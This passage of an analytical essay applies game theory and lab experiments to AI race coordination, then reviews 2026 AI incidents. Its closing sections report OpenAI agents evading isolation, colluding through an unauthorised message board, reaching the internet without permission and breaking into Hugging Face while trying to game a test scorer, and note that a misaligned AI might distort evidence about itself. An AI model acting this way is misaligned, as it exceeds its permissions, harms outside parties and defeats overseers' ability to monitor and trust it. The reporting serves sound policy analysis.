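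| Government | Cost of accelerating | Probability | Statement | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 1.12 | 14% | Dove | Accelerates |
| Fairly tough | 1.12 to 1.58 | 6% | Hawk | Restrains itself if its rival also said "hawk", otherwise accelerates |
| Normal | Above 1.58 | 80% | Dove | Restrains itself if its rival also said "dove", otherwise accelerates |

A very tough government says "dove" because that gives it the best chance of racing against a restrained rival. A fairly tough government cares most about matching its rival, so it says "hawk", which provokes more races but always lets it know what its rival will do next. A normal government says "dove". If both governments say "dove", a normal government faces a 15 per cent chance that its rival is very tough and will exploit it, but it still prefers that risk to accelerating.

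Talk works here because it separates the fairly tough governments from those that say "dove". Without talk, fear spreads through a continuous range of governments, each slightly less eager to race than the one before. Removing the fairly tough ones leaves a gap in that range, so the fear doesn't spread to the less eager governments.

In the example, talk raises the chance of joint restraint from zero to 65 per cent. The chance that only one government races is 22 per cent, and the chance that both race is 13 per cent. Every possible government expects to do better than it would without talk. Baliga and Sjöström's main result is that the chance of a race falls close to zero when committed racers are rare enough, but they may have to be very rare. In this example, joint restraint reaches 96 per cent only if at most about one possible government in 15,000 is a committed racer.

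Talk makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it, because governments can ignore each other's statements, and then the race resumes. Talk doesn't help at all in a prisoner's dilemma, which is what RAND's example becomes if both countries estimate the damage c at less than 2. Baliga and Sjöström add that talk doesn't help if the problem is an imperfect warning system. Diplomats could therefore use talks to find out whether a rival would hold back if they did, but they would need another way to determine how dangerous an AI system is.

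Baliga and Sjöström describe historical cases in which governments used each kind of statement, with mixed results. Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, Germany responded aggressively, and an arms race followed. In 1935 Hitler accepted limits on the German fleet that he didn't intend to respect. The United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the test ban treaty of 1963. These cases illustrate the strategies but don't test the model, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the talks.

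### A provocation from a third party

Talk can also make a race more likely if it comes from someone who wants one. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who knows how country A's government feels about conflict and can act only by making public statements. Everyone knows that this extremist wants country A to be aggressive and country B to be peaceful. In the case of AI, the extremist could be an official or contractor who wants A to accelerate and announces that A is about to win the race.

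A provocation can influence B even though the extremist's motives are obvious, because the extremist doesn't always gain from one. It makes B more aggressive, which the extremist dislikes, so it is worthwhile only if it pushes A from restraint into a race. That can happen only if A's government is wavering. B therefore learns from the provocation that A is about to accelerate, and usually accelerates too. A foresees this, and its own best response is to accelerate.

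Suppose costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, holding back alone loses 6, and racing against a restrained rival gains 2. There are now also governments that hold back whatever their rivals do.

| Situation | Chance that A accelerates | Chance that B accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| No extremist | 33% | 33% |
| Extremist provokes (10% of the time) | 100% | 60% |
| Extremist stays silent (90% of the time) | 38% | 35% |

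The extremist's silence also does harm, because it suggests to B that A isn't wavering. A wavering government would have held back if there had been no extremist, so ruling out that kind of government makes B more suspicious. Overall, the extremist reduces the chance of joint restraint from 44 to 36 per cent.

The two governments can't easily agree to ignore a provocation. Even a government that planned to race would want the other to calm down, so an appeal for calm reveals little about the sender's plans. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who doesn't respond may look weak at home and lose office.

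A known pacifist cannot use the same method to calm a coordination game. They would always send whichever message made B less aggressive, so the message would carry no information. Provocation fails if the rival tends to back down when threatened. In that case, Baliga and Sjöström find that pacifists can influence the outcome by persuading one side to yield while the other becomes more aggressive.

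### Warnings from parties with something to gain

A neutral panel's warning can influence every rival at once, but many warnings about AI come from companies and governments with interests of their own. A developer might warn about its own product because it is worried, because strict rules would burden smaller competitors, or because investors like to hear that a product is powerful.

In RAND's example with a possible loss of 10, a government has reason to join in restraint once it puts the chance of danger above 20 per cent. Suppose its estimate starts at 10 per cent, and it expects the developer to issue a warning 95 per cent of the time if the danger is real and 70 per cent of the time if it isn't. A warning then raises the estimate only to 13 per cent. Suppose the developer instead delays a profitable release, which the government would expect 60 per cent of the time if the danger is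 real and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. The delay raises the estimate to 40 per cent, which is above the threshold.

But a costly action doesn't guarantee the desired response. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) models a policymaker, such as a central bank, that can make an attack on its currency more expensive before speculators decide whether to attack. The speculators have private evidence about the bank's strength, θ. The attack succeeds if the share of speculators who join exceeds θ, which is also how much the bank values the currency's survival before any attack.

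If the bank couldn't act, there would be a single equilibrium. For example, if a speculator pays 0.5 to attack and receives 1 if the attack succeeds, the currency falls whenever θ is below 0.5. Suppose instead that the bank has a defence that costs it 0.2, and that the speculators' evidence has an error of 0.1. If speculators ignore the defence, no bank pays for it, and the currency still falls whenever θ is below 0.5. If speculators treat the defence as a reason to hold off, banks with a θ between 0.20 and 0.37 use it, and the currency falls only when θ is below 0.20. Weaker banks don't use the defence because it costs more than the currency is worth to them, and stronger banks don't because the attacks they face are too small to justify the expense.

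The defence therefore shows that the bank is neither hopelessly weak nor very strong. Speculators can then respond in more than one way, and each response makes sense if they expect others to do the same. Angeletos and colleagues find many such equilibria, even when speculators observe the policy with small private errors. In one example in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025), signalling benefits a policymaker in a strong position and harms one in a weak position when attackers' private information is fairly imprecise.

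Angeletos and colleagues study costly policies, so their findings apply to AI warnings only by analogy. A developer that delays a release probably thinks the danger is serious enough to justify the lost sales, but not so advanced that a delay would be pointless. Its rivals could respond by delaying their own products or taking its customers. Each rival has reason to delay if it expects the others to do the same, but if they all expect each other to take the customers, the developer loses money and the race continues.

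A state that urges restraint while it is behind faces similar suspicion, because it would gain time if the leader stopped, whether or not the danger was real. Its appeals are therefore weak evidence of what it believes, and limits on its own work would be more convincing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard must fear losing control much more than a clear leader must before it will join a pause. A laggard that let inspectors verify its pause would therefore give stronger evidence of that fear than a leader that did the same.

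### Bias that everyone expects

People can discount a biased source if they know how large the bias is. If they don't, the bias can mislead them even when everyone expects it. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) studies a regime that falls only if enough citizens join an uprising. Citizens are unsure how well the regime could resist, and the regime can pay for propaganda that makes it look stronger than it is.

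A simplified case shows why expecting the bias isn't enough. Suppose a regime is equally likely to be moderately strong, so that it falls if all citizens rebel, or so strong that it survives anything. A citizen who rebels loses 0.6, and success is worth 1. Without propaganda, citizens could recognise a moderately strong regime, and each would gain 0.4 overall if they all rebelled. If a moderately strong regime can make itself look very strong, citizens who know about the trick still can't tell which regime they face. Their chance of success is at most one half, so the expected benefit of rebelling is at most 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 they would lose, and nobody rebels.

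Edmond finds that, with a fixed number of sources, the regime is harder to overthrow if each source is precise enough. One reason is that precise signals cluster tightly, so a small bias pushes many of them past the cutoff for rebelling. Suppose citizens rebel if their signal of the regime's strength is below 0.5, and its true strength is 0.45. If the signals have an error of 0.1, an upward bias of 0.15 cuts the share of rebels from 69 to 16 per cent. If the error is 0.5, the same bias cuts it only from 54 to 42 per cent. In Edmond's full model, citizens also adjust their cutoff because they expect the bias.

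By contrast, having more sources of information makes the regime easier to overthrow, unless it can manipulate many sources with almost as little effort as one. By analogy, a company that wanted to prevent an AI pause might exaggerate how easily development would move abroad. Governments would be harder to mislead if they consulted several independent sources than if they relied on one very precise source that the company could influence.

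Research on industry-funded doubt studies less wary audiences. In 2018 the economists Yann Bramoullé and Caroline Orset modelled an industry that pays for reports saying its activity is harmless, and citizens who treat these reports like any other science. As scientists become more convinced of the harm, the industry spends more on reassurance, then abruptly stops when persuasion becomes too expensive. In 2016 Jesse Shapiro modelled a journalist who knows the facts but reports the false claims of special interests to avoid appearing partisan, which can leave voters uninformed. Shapiro argued that this fits the evidence on public ignorance about climate change.

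When rivals need each other's cooperation, a campaign to create doubt about the threat may prevent that cooperation without persuading any of them. Two countries that both take the danger seriously may still race if each suspects that an industry campaign has persuaded the other that AI is safe.

A misaligned AI might also distort the evidence about itself, which would make its own reports and its behaviour in tests less reliable.

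### Informing each side or creating common knowledge

Shared testing, inspections and incident reports could reduce these problems, but how much they help depends on who learns the results and who knows the others have learned them.

Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, show that actors can share a lot of evidence and still fail to coordinate. In their model, each actor starts with one piece of evidence about whether conditions favour a risky action. The action pays off only if conditions are favourable and all the actor's immediate neighbours in a network take it too. Before choosing, each actor sees the evidence of everyone within a certain number of links. As that number grows, every actor becomes almost certain whether conditions are favourable.

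Suppose the actors are AI companies arranged in a line, and the risky action is restraint. Each company runs one test, which is right 80 per cent of the time. A company that restrains itself gains 1 if the danger is real and its neighbours join in, and loses 9 otherwise, so it must be 90 per cent sure that both conditions hold. Rospuskova and colleagues' result implies that no company restrains itself, however many test results it sees.

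This happens because each company sees all but one of the test results that the next company sees. A distant company whose results are mostly reassuring carries on. The company beside it can't see one of those results, so it always sees at least a 20 per cent chance that its neighbour has exactly that evidence. It therefore can't be 90 per cent sure that its neighbour will show restraint, and it carries on as well. The same reasoning applies to each company in turn until it reaches one that has seen only alarming results.

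On a two-dimensional grid, companies that share results over a large enough distance can restrain themselves almost every time the danger is real. Neighbours on a grid each see many results that the other doesn't, but the average of many results is easier to predict than a single result. So a company can be confident about what its neighbours have seen, even though more of their evidence is hidden from it.

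Rospuskova and colleagues assume an infinite network and honest sharing, but AI development has a few main rivals with reasons to lie. Because there are so few, they can all look at the same evidence together, which avoids the problem with passing reports along a chain of allies. The table shows how the same measures could either inform each side or create common knowledge.

| Measure | Informs each side | Creates common knowledge |
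|---|---|---|
| Testing | Laboratories send each other their results | Teams from all sides run the test and see the result together |
| Inspection | Each government inspects the other in secret | Joint inspectors report to all governments at once |
| Incident reporting | A company tells its own government | All rivals receive the same report, with a list of who received it |

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026 could help or hinder coordination, depending on whether each side knows what the other has received.

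Joint tests also reduce the suspicion that a rival is issuing a warning out of self-interest. When a rival reports an alarming result, a government must consider whether the rival would have reported it even if it were false, but it has less reason to discount the result if its own scientists helped choose and run the test. Inspections show whether a rival is keeping to an agreement, not whether AI is dangerous, so a government that thinks AI is safe may still want to race after an inspection finds no violations.

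Making test results common knowledge can also do harm. A joint test with reassuring results would make each side more confident that its rivals will race. If a test revealed how capable each side's systems are, two states could also learn that they are nearly level, which in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model leads both to cut corners on safety. Rivals could reduce this second risk by testing whether a system obeys its operators and resists misuse, without publishing how capable it is.

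## Do people in experiments behave as the models predict?

The global-game argument and the claim that tiny doubts can ruin joint action both assume that people reason at length about what others will do. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as if they reasoned this way. The experiments can't reproduce a rivalry between governments, but researchers can set the payoffs, decide who knows what, and repeat the same situation many times.

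### A risky choice for fifteen students

The main laboratory test of global games is *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004). An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes the experiment in detail. The players were 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona. They played in groups of 15 and earned roughly 14 to 22 euros each.

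Each student chose many times between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option paid a fixed 20 or 50 points. The risky one paid Y points, where Y ranged from 10 to 90, if enough of the group chose it, and nothing otherwise. Fewer students were needed when Y was higher: in most sessions, ten when Y was 40 but only five when Y was 60. In 13 of the sessions, everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private signal within 10 points of Y.

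The experiment modeled a currency attack but used neutral labels, so the risky option could equally represent a joint pause in AI development that fails unless enough companies take part.

Students did use cutoffs, choosing the safe option below some value and the risky one above it. About 92 per cent of first-time players' strategies fitted this pattern, and the share was much the same with public and private information.

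To find the theoretical cutoff, suppose the safe option pays 20 and Y is 44, so that nine students must take the risk for it to pay off. A student who thinks every number of others from 0 to 14 is equally likely to join puts the chance that at least eight will join at 7 in 15. The risky option is then worth 44 × 7/15 = 20.5, just above the safe payment. If Y is just below 44, the risky option needs ten students and is worth less than 20. The cutoff is therefore 44 when private errors are tiny, and 42 with the errors the students actually faced.

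| Cutoff for the risky option | Safe option pays 20 | Safe option pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 20 | 50 |
| Observed average, public information | 38 | 53 |
| Observed average, private signals | 42 | 57 |
| Predicted, private signals | 42 | 66 |
| Predicted, tiny private errors | 44 | 64 |
| Count on nobody else | 76 | 76 |

The prediction for private signals was accurate when the safe option paid 20 but much too high when it paid 50. Students generally took the risk more readily than theory predicts. With public information, they behaved roughly as if they expected each of the others to join with probability two thirds, although Heinemann and colleagues found this rule only after seeing the data.

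The theory was more accurate about the direction in which cutoffs changed. They rose when the safe option paid more and when the risky option needed more participants, as the global-game solution predicts.

Practice did not bring students closer to the predicted cutoff. Heinemann's *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games* reports two longer sessions of 40 rounds with private signals and a safe payment of 50. The average cutoffs were 60 and 56, well below the predicted 66, even though repeatedly eliminating bad strategies leaves only one solution. He suggests that students kept using lower cutoffs because they all earned more that way.

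### Did public information make behaviour unstable?

When everyone knows Y and the safe option pays 20, any cutoff between 20 and 76 can be an equilibrium, so groups could differ widely or change their behaviour without warning. In the experiment, the cutoffs for success varied little across groups, and about as much with public information as with private signals (standard deviations of 4.5 and 4.0 points). Within a group that knew Y, the cutoff hardly moved after the first round.

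The remaining variation would still matter for predicting what a particular group would do. At a Y of 43, for example, the session records imply that the risky option would have succeeded in six of the nine first-time groups with public information, failed in two, and gone either way in one. With private signals, it would have succeeded in three of ten groups, failed in six, and gone either way in one.

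Public information therefore made joint action more likely without making it less predictable. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use public evidence to start joint restraint, but these students knew the exact value of Y. A real warning about AI would be an uncertain estimate, and each government would weigh it against its own evidence.

An earlier experiment by Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter found no clear difference between public and private information. Students in both conditions settled on the risk-dominant choice, which in that game was also the safest one. Heinemann and colleagues suggest the experiment might have missed subtle effects because it had only five possible states.

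A group's earlier experience also affected its choices. When the safe payment was 20, groups that had started with a payment of 50 had cutoffs about 5 points lower than groups that had started at 20. The risky option needs fewer participants to succeed at the values where it beats a payment of 50, and success at this easier task may have made students more willing to trust each other with a harder one. If AI companies behaved similarly, a modest agreement that worked could make a more demanding one easier to reach.

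### Weighing a public signal

In an experiment published in 2014, Cornand and Heinemann tested whether people overweight public signals as Morris and Shin's beauty contest model predicts. Players relied more on the public signal than on an equally accurate private one, but less than the equilibrium predicts. Their choices fitted a model in which people think only a couple of steps ahead.

The earlier beauty-contest example suggests how much this matters. With public evidence one-eighth as precise as private evidence and r at ¾, accuracy alone justifies a weight of 11 per cent on the public signal, but the equilibrium weight is 33 per cent. If each person instead assumes that the others simply report their best estimate of the truth, and reasons no further, the weight is 19 per cent. The average squared error is then 0.94, compared with 1.33 in equilibrium and 1.00 with no public signal. The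 public signal therefore increases the error of perfect reasoners but slightly reduces the error of people who reason less.

Limited reasoning should also weaken the publicity multiplier, which relies on each side expecting the other to react to its reaction, and so on without end. Heinemann and colleagues cite experiments in which people didn't reason beyond three levels. A public warning about AI might therefore encourage restraint less than the theory suggests, and a public reassurance might discourage it less.

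### When private evidence becomes very good

In theory, people with very precise private signals end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Szkup and Trevino (2020), in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, found that players with such signals instead came close to the equilibrium that was best for all of them. Changes in precision also moved the cutoffs in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

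Szkup and Trevino attribute their results to biased beliefs, which they call "sentiments". Players were too optimistic about others' willingness to join when signals were precise and too pessimistic when signals were noisy. To test this explanation, the researchers asked players what they expected others to do and what they thought others expected.

In the linear example, the cutoff equals the probability an undecided actor assigns to its rival carrying on. If precise evidence lowered that probability from 50 to 20 per cent, the cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. Two governments facing a danger of 0.4 would then both hold back, although the standard theory predicts a race. This optimism about the rival has the same effect as a high value of q in Izmalkov and Yildiz's model.

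People who all see nearly the same thing seem to treat it as if they all knew it, which is the most important experimental challenge to the argument that a little private doubt can stop everyone from acting. But evidence about misaligned AI is rarely that clear, and the same experiment found that people with noisy evidence were too pessimistic about others. So imprecise evidence may hinder coordination more than the theory implies, even though tiny errors hinder it less.

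None of these players had reason to think that their partners interpreted signals differently or started from different priors, and they all had the same stakes. In *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games* (Heinemann, 2024), players had unequal stakes, and the global-game solution predicted their choices worse than the crude rule of treating every level of participation as equally likely. Researchers modelling unequal AI rivals might therefore do better starting with that rule.

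### Ten players and a catastrophe

In 2012 the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested Barrett's theory that doubt about a threshold ruins cooperation while doubt about the size of the harm does not. They put students in groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten of the chips were worth €0.10 each and ten were worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, a catastrophe cost every member €15.

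In the simplest version, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips. If each student gives 15, one who holds back a single chip saves €1 but brings on a loss of €15, so contributing is an equilibrium. Most groups avoided the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, each extra chip reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the student who contributed it. With the €0.05 return, the student got back €0.20 for a chip worth €1. The ten students together got back €2 per chip, but each did better by keeping the chip. Contributions collapsed, and groups almost always suffered the catastrophe.

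The students could propose a group target and pledge contributions before deciding how much to give, but neither the targets nor the pledges were binding. When the threshold was uncertain, they supported collective goals but contributed too little to meet them. Governments that sign a statement about AI risk and then don't change what they do would be doing something similar.

A second experiment, published in 2014, varied how uncertain the threshold was. With the same stakes, a range of 145 to 155 makes the last €1 chip worth €1.55 to its contributor, but a range of 140 to 160 makes it worth only €0.80. The incentive to complete the group's contribution therefore disappears somewhere between the two. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similarly sharp change in behaviour, with groups often avoiding the catastrophe when the uncertainty was narrow but almost never when it was wide.

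These results match the earlier example of five AI companies, in which a pause survived if the companies knew roughly how many of them it needed. They also suggest that a small improvement in knowledge may not help unless it takes the group past the dividing line. Shrinking the range from 100 wide to 30 wide would remove most of the uncertainty, but each contributor would still get back only €0.55 for the last €1 contributed.

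Barrett and Dannenberg gave every player the same information about the threshold and the loss, so their experiments show the effect of shared uncertainty rather than the private uncertainty that Heinemann and colleagues studied.

Group size also affects coordination. In experiments from 1990 by John Van Huyck and colleagues, which Heinemann and colleagues discuss, groups of 14 to 16 never did better than the most cautious outcome when success depended on everyone, while pairs reached the best outcome. These results are more encouraging if AI restraint depends on two powers than if every capable company has to take part.

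### An AI race played online

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) framed their game as a race between two technology companies. They recruited 471 members of the public through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished the experiment. Of those analysed, 44 per cent were South African. Players received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

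In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but could lose everything in a "setback". The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

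Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time at both 60 and 90 per cent. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60 per cent, and that willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

The level of risk may have mattered so little because the payoffs reward being slightly less careful than the rival, whatever the maximum risk. In a race of nine rounds, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright against a rival who never does. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that single choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. The player earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 if both players always choose Safe.

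The findings the paper emphasises come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing the data. In these analyses, a rival's Unsafe choice roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round. The same pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in a different type of analysis, which they had planned beforehand. The evidence that falling behind led to Unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead made Unsafe choices less likely after both players had chosen Safe, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113).

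This experiment is more about competition than about a disputed catastrophe. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, and both players knew the exact risk. The results fit the idea that racing spreads by imitation, but they don't show what people do when one rival believes in a shared danger and the other doesn't.

### Role-playing governments and companies

Intelligence Rising comes closer to the politics of AI, although it is a role-playing exercise and not a controlled experiment. Participants play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, competing to develop advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the three lead facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

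Races usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies tended to side with their own country. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it. Even after players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another, and deception was common. Still, good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate.

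These patterns fit several of the models. When companies talk about safety while neglecting it, rivals learn nothing from promises that are easy to make. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are tempted into secret breaches when rivals see their progress late. But the evidence consists of the facilitators' recollections, which an outside expert collected through structured questioning, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't compare games that differ in only one respect. The designers also built the exercise partly to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and a sceptic could fairly say that the players were responding to a danger already written into the scenario.

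### Advice from language models

Officials may ask AI systems for advice on strategic decisions, so how these systems handle coordination games could affect real choices. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,535 written scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios to fit standard two-player games.

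On average, the models chose the action that was best for both sides together 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 47 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent in stag hunts, which are coordination games where joint action is best but acting alone leaves a player worse off. Behaviour varied widely around these averages.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
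| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Flash roughly followed the game-theoretic strategy for a self-interested player who trusts its partner, usually defecting when defecting gave it a higher payoff and cooperating when cooperation was an equilibrium. GPT-5.2 cooperated less often in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma, although each side has a better reason to cooperate in the stag hunt. Two governments with identical interests could therefore receive opposite advice if they consulted different models.

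Presentation also affected the models' choices. Adding explicit payoffs to the prisoner's dilemma and chicken scenarios lowered the share of socially best choices by about 11 percentage points. In chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and both suffer badly if neither does. When researchers stripped the prisoner's dilemmas down to the numbers, the models chose the self-interested action about 91 per cent of the time.

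Cobben and colleagues also tested remedies on six of the models by adding text to the scenarios. Telling a model that a trusted mediator would privately recommend an action to each side raised the share of socially best choices by 31 percentage points, the largest gain of any remedy. A mediator could also restore coordination in the electronic mail game. But rival governments would have to be convinced that the mediator was trustworthy, while the models were simply told so.

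Messages between players helped on average but made outcomes worse in the game of chicken. After learning that the other side would give way, models often pressed on, and the share of mutual disasters, in which neither side gave way, rose from 6 to 26 per cent. Talk between AI rivals could also backfire if each would rather race while the other holds back.

The benchmark mostly pairs each model with a copy of itself, which makes coordination easier. Results were six points lower on average when different models played each other. In the scenarios, both sides also know what is at stake, so the benchmark doesn't test what a model recommends when its user believes a warning and the rival doesn't.

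### What can students tell us about governments?

The small payments are an obvious weakness of these experiments, but Heinemann reports two sessions that give a little evidence on the effect of larger ones. In these sessions, one point was worth one euro for selected decisions. With a safe payment of 20, the average cutoff rose from about 38 to 47 with public information and from 42 to 56 with private signals. He attributes this to risk aversion. Larger stakes seem to have made students more reluctant to rely on others, though each figure comes from a single group.

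It is unclear whether governments would also become more reluctant. The students had an option that paid a guaranteed amount whatever anyone else did. A government that continues to race has no such guarantee, because a catastrophe could harm it as well. If it saw racing as the bigger gamble, caution might make it more willing to hold back.

The students also had more practice than a government would. They made 160 decisions and learned after each round what the others had done. In the first round, only about 11 of the 15 students in a typical group used a sensible cutoff, compared with at least 13 by the end. A government deciding whether to join the first international pause would be more like a student in the first round, although it would have advisers and more time. It would also have to satisfy voters, companies and its own officials, who may disagree about the danger.

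Experiments are therefore better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. It seems reasonable to expect that governments, like students, will find it harder to act together when they need more participants or don't know how much restraint is enough. The laboratory results don't justify treating a cutoff of 0.5, or a two-thirds chance that others will join, as a forecast for the United States and China.

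None of these experiments combines the features that make AI rivalry difficult. The catastrophe games give players no private evidence about the danger they share, and the global-game experiments don't include a shared catastrophe. A more relevant experiment would give a few players private signals of how bad a catastrophe would be, then add either a public warning or a pair of expert panels that disagree. It would also ask each player how worried they thought the others were.

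Such an experiment could test a prediction from the calculations on rival expert camps. If one side's experts remain alarmed while the other side's become more reassuring, the first side should become less willing to show restraint, even though its own view of the danger has changed little. If players ignored what the other side's experts said, higher-order beliefs would matter less in practice than they do in the theory.

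Researchers can give players private signals far more easily than different priors. They could instead recruit people who already disagree, such as worried and sceptical AI researchers, and have them compete for the same prize in a game that uses warnings about real AI systems. Running the game with serving officials from rival countries would show whether the results hold for people who make such decisions.

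## What did the AI incidents and warnings of 2026 lead to?

The experiments couldn't recruit executives and officials, but in 2026 these people had to respond to real warnings about AI. Several companies slowed some of their own work, rivals publicly endorsed a slower pace, and the United States and China agreed to talk. But none of the agreements reached by early October limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

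Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) dates the first warning to 7 April, when Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed days earlier to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

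### The attack on Hugging Face

The most influential warning of the year was the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, and most of the evidence stayed inside the company for weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't understand what this meant, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. Agents then broke into Hugging Face and obtained some private data.

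Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so the next day in a joint announcement with Hugging Face (2026). One team had seen warning signs about six weeks before the attack, but the company didn't act on them. Most of the models don't capture this, because they treat a company as one actor that knows what its evidence shows.

On 26 August OpenAI published its findings, and so did three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly, more than 90 per cent joined in, although they realised it was unethical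 and outside their task. They were trying to game the test's automatic scorer but had misunderstood it, so by OpenAI's account the attack did not improve their results.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their report therefore can't confirm what OpenAI says about the missed warnings in May or its response afterwards.

### Misaligned AI or poor security?

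The agents were misaligned by the definition used here, since they pursued an aim that their developers didn't intend and would have rejected. But that aim was to pass a test, and a July 2026 Fortune article quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) uses the same phrase. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, feared it might be the last warning. Security specialists emphasised more familiar problems. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focuses on weak monitoring and governance.

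OpenAI's report contains evidence for both readings. The company's monitoring system wasn't running on these tests, and OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In later tests, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. Both findings suggest that ordinary safeguards could have prevented the attack. But safeguards wouldn't remove a model's tendency to cheat. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during a run that helped produce the main model involved.

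Executives who took the incident equally seriously could disagree about whether it called for joint restraint, depending on which of the two readings they accepted. If the cause was poor security, each company can largely fix the problem alone, whatever its rivals do. If training tends to produce agents like these and safeguards won't keep up, one company's caution may not protect it from another's system.

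### A letter about common knowledge

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,171 early signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down "if it ever becomes necessary". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likewise stresses, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the signatories were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown.

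John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Unlike the surveys, the letter let each company see that senior people at its rivals were worried, and that those rivals could see the same about its own senior people. It showed much less about what any company would do. The signatories agreed that the world might need a way to slow or stop AI development, but not when anyone should use it. They also worked for American companies, so their signatures are little evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

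Axios called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because a company or country that slows down alone risks defeat. The same risk exists in many coordination games, and the letter leaves open whether a company would still race if it were sure the others had slowed down.

### Who stopped, and for how long?

After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted a little over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

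On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents.

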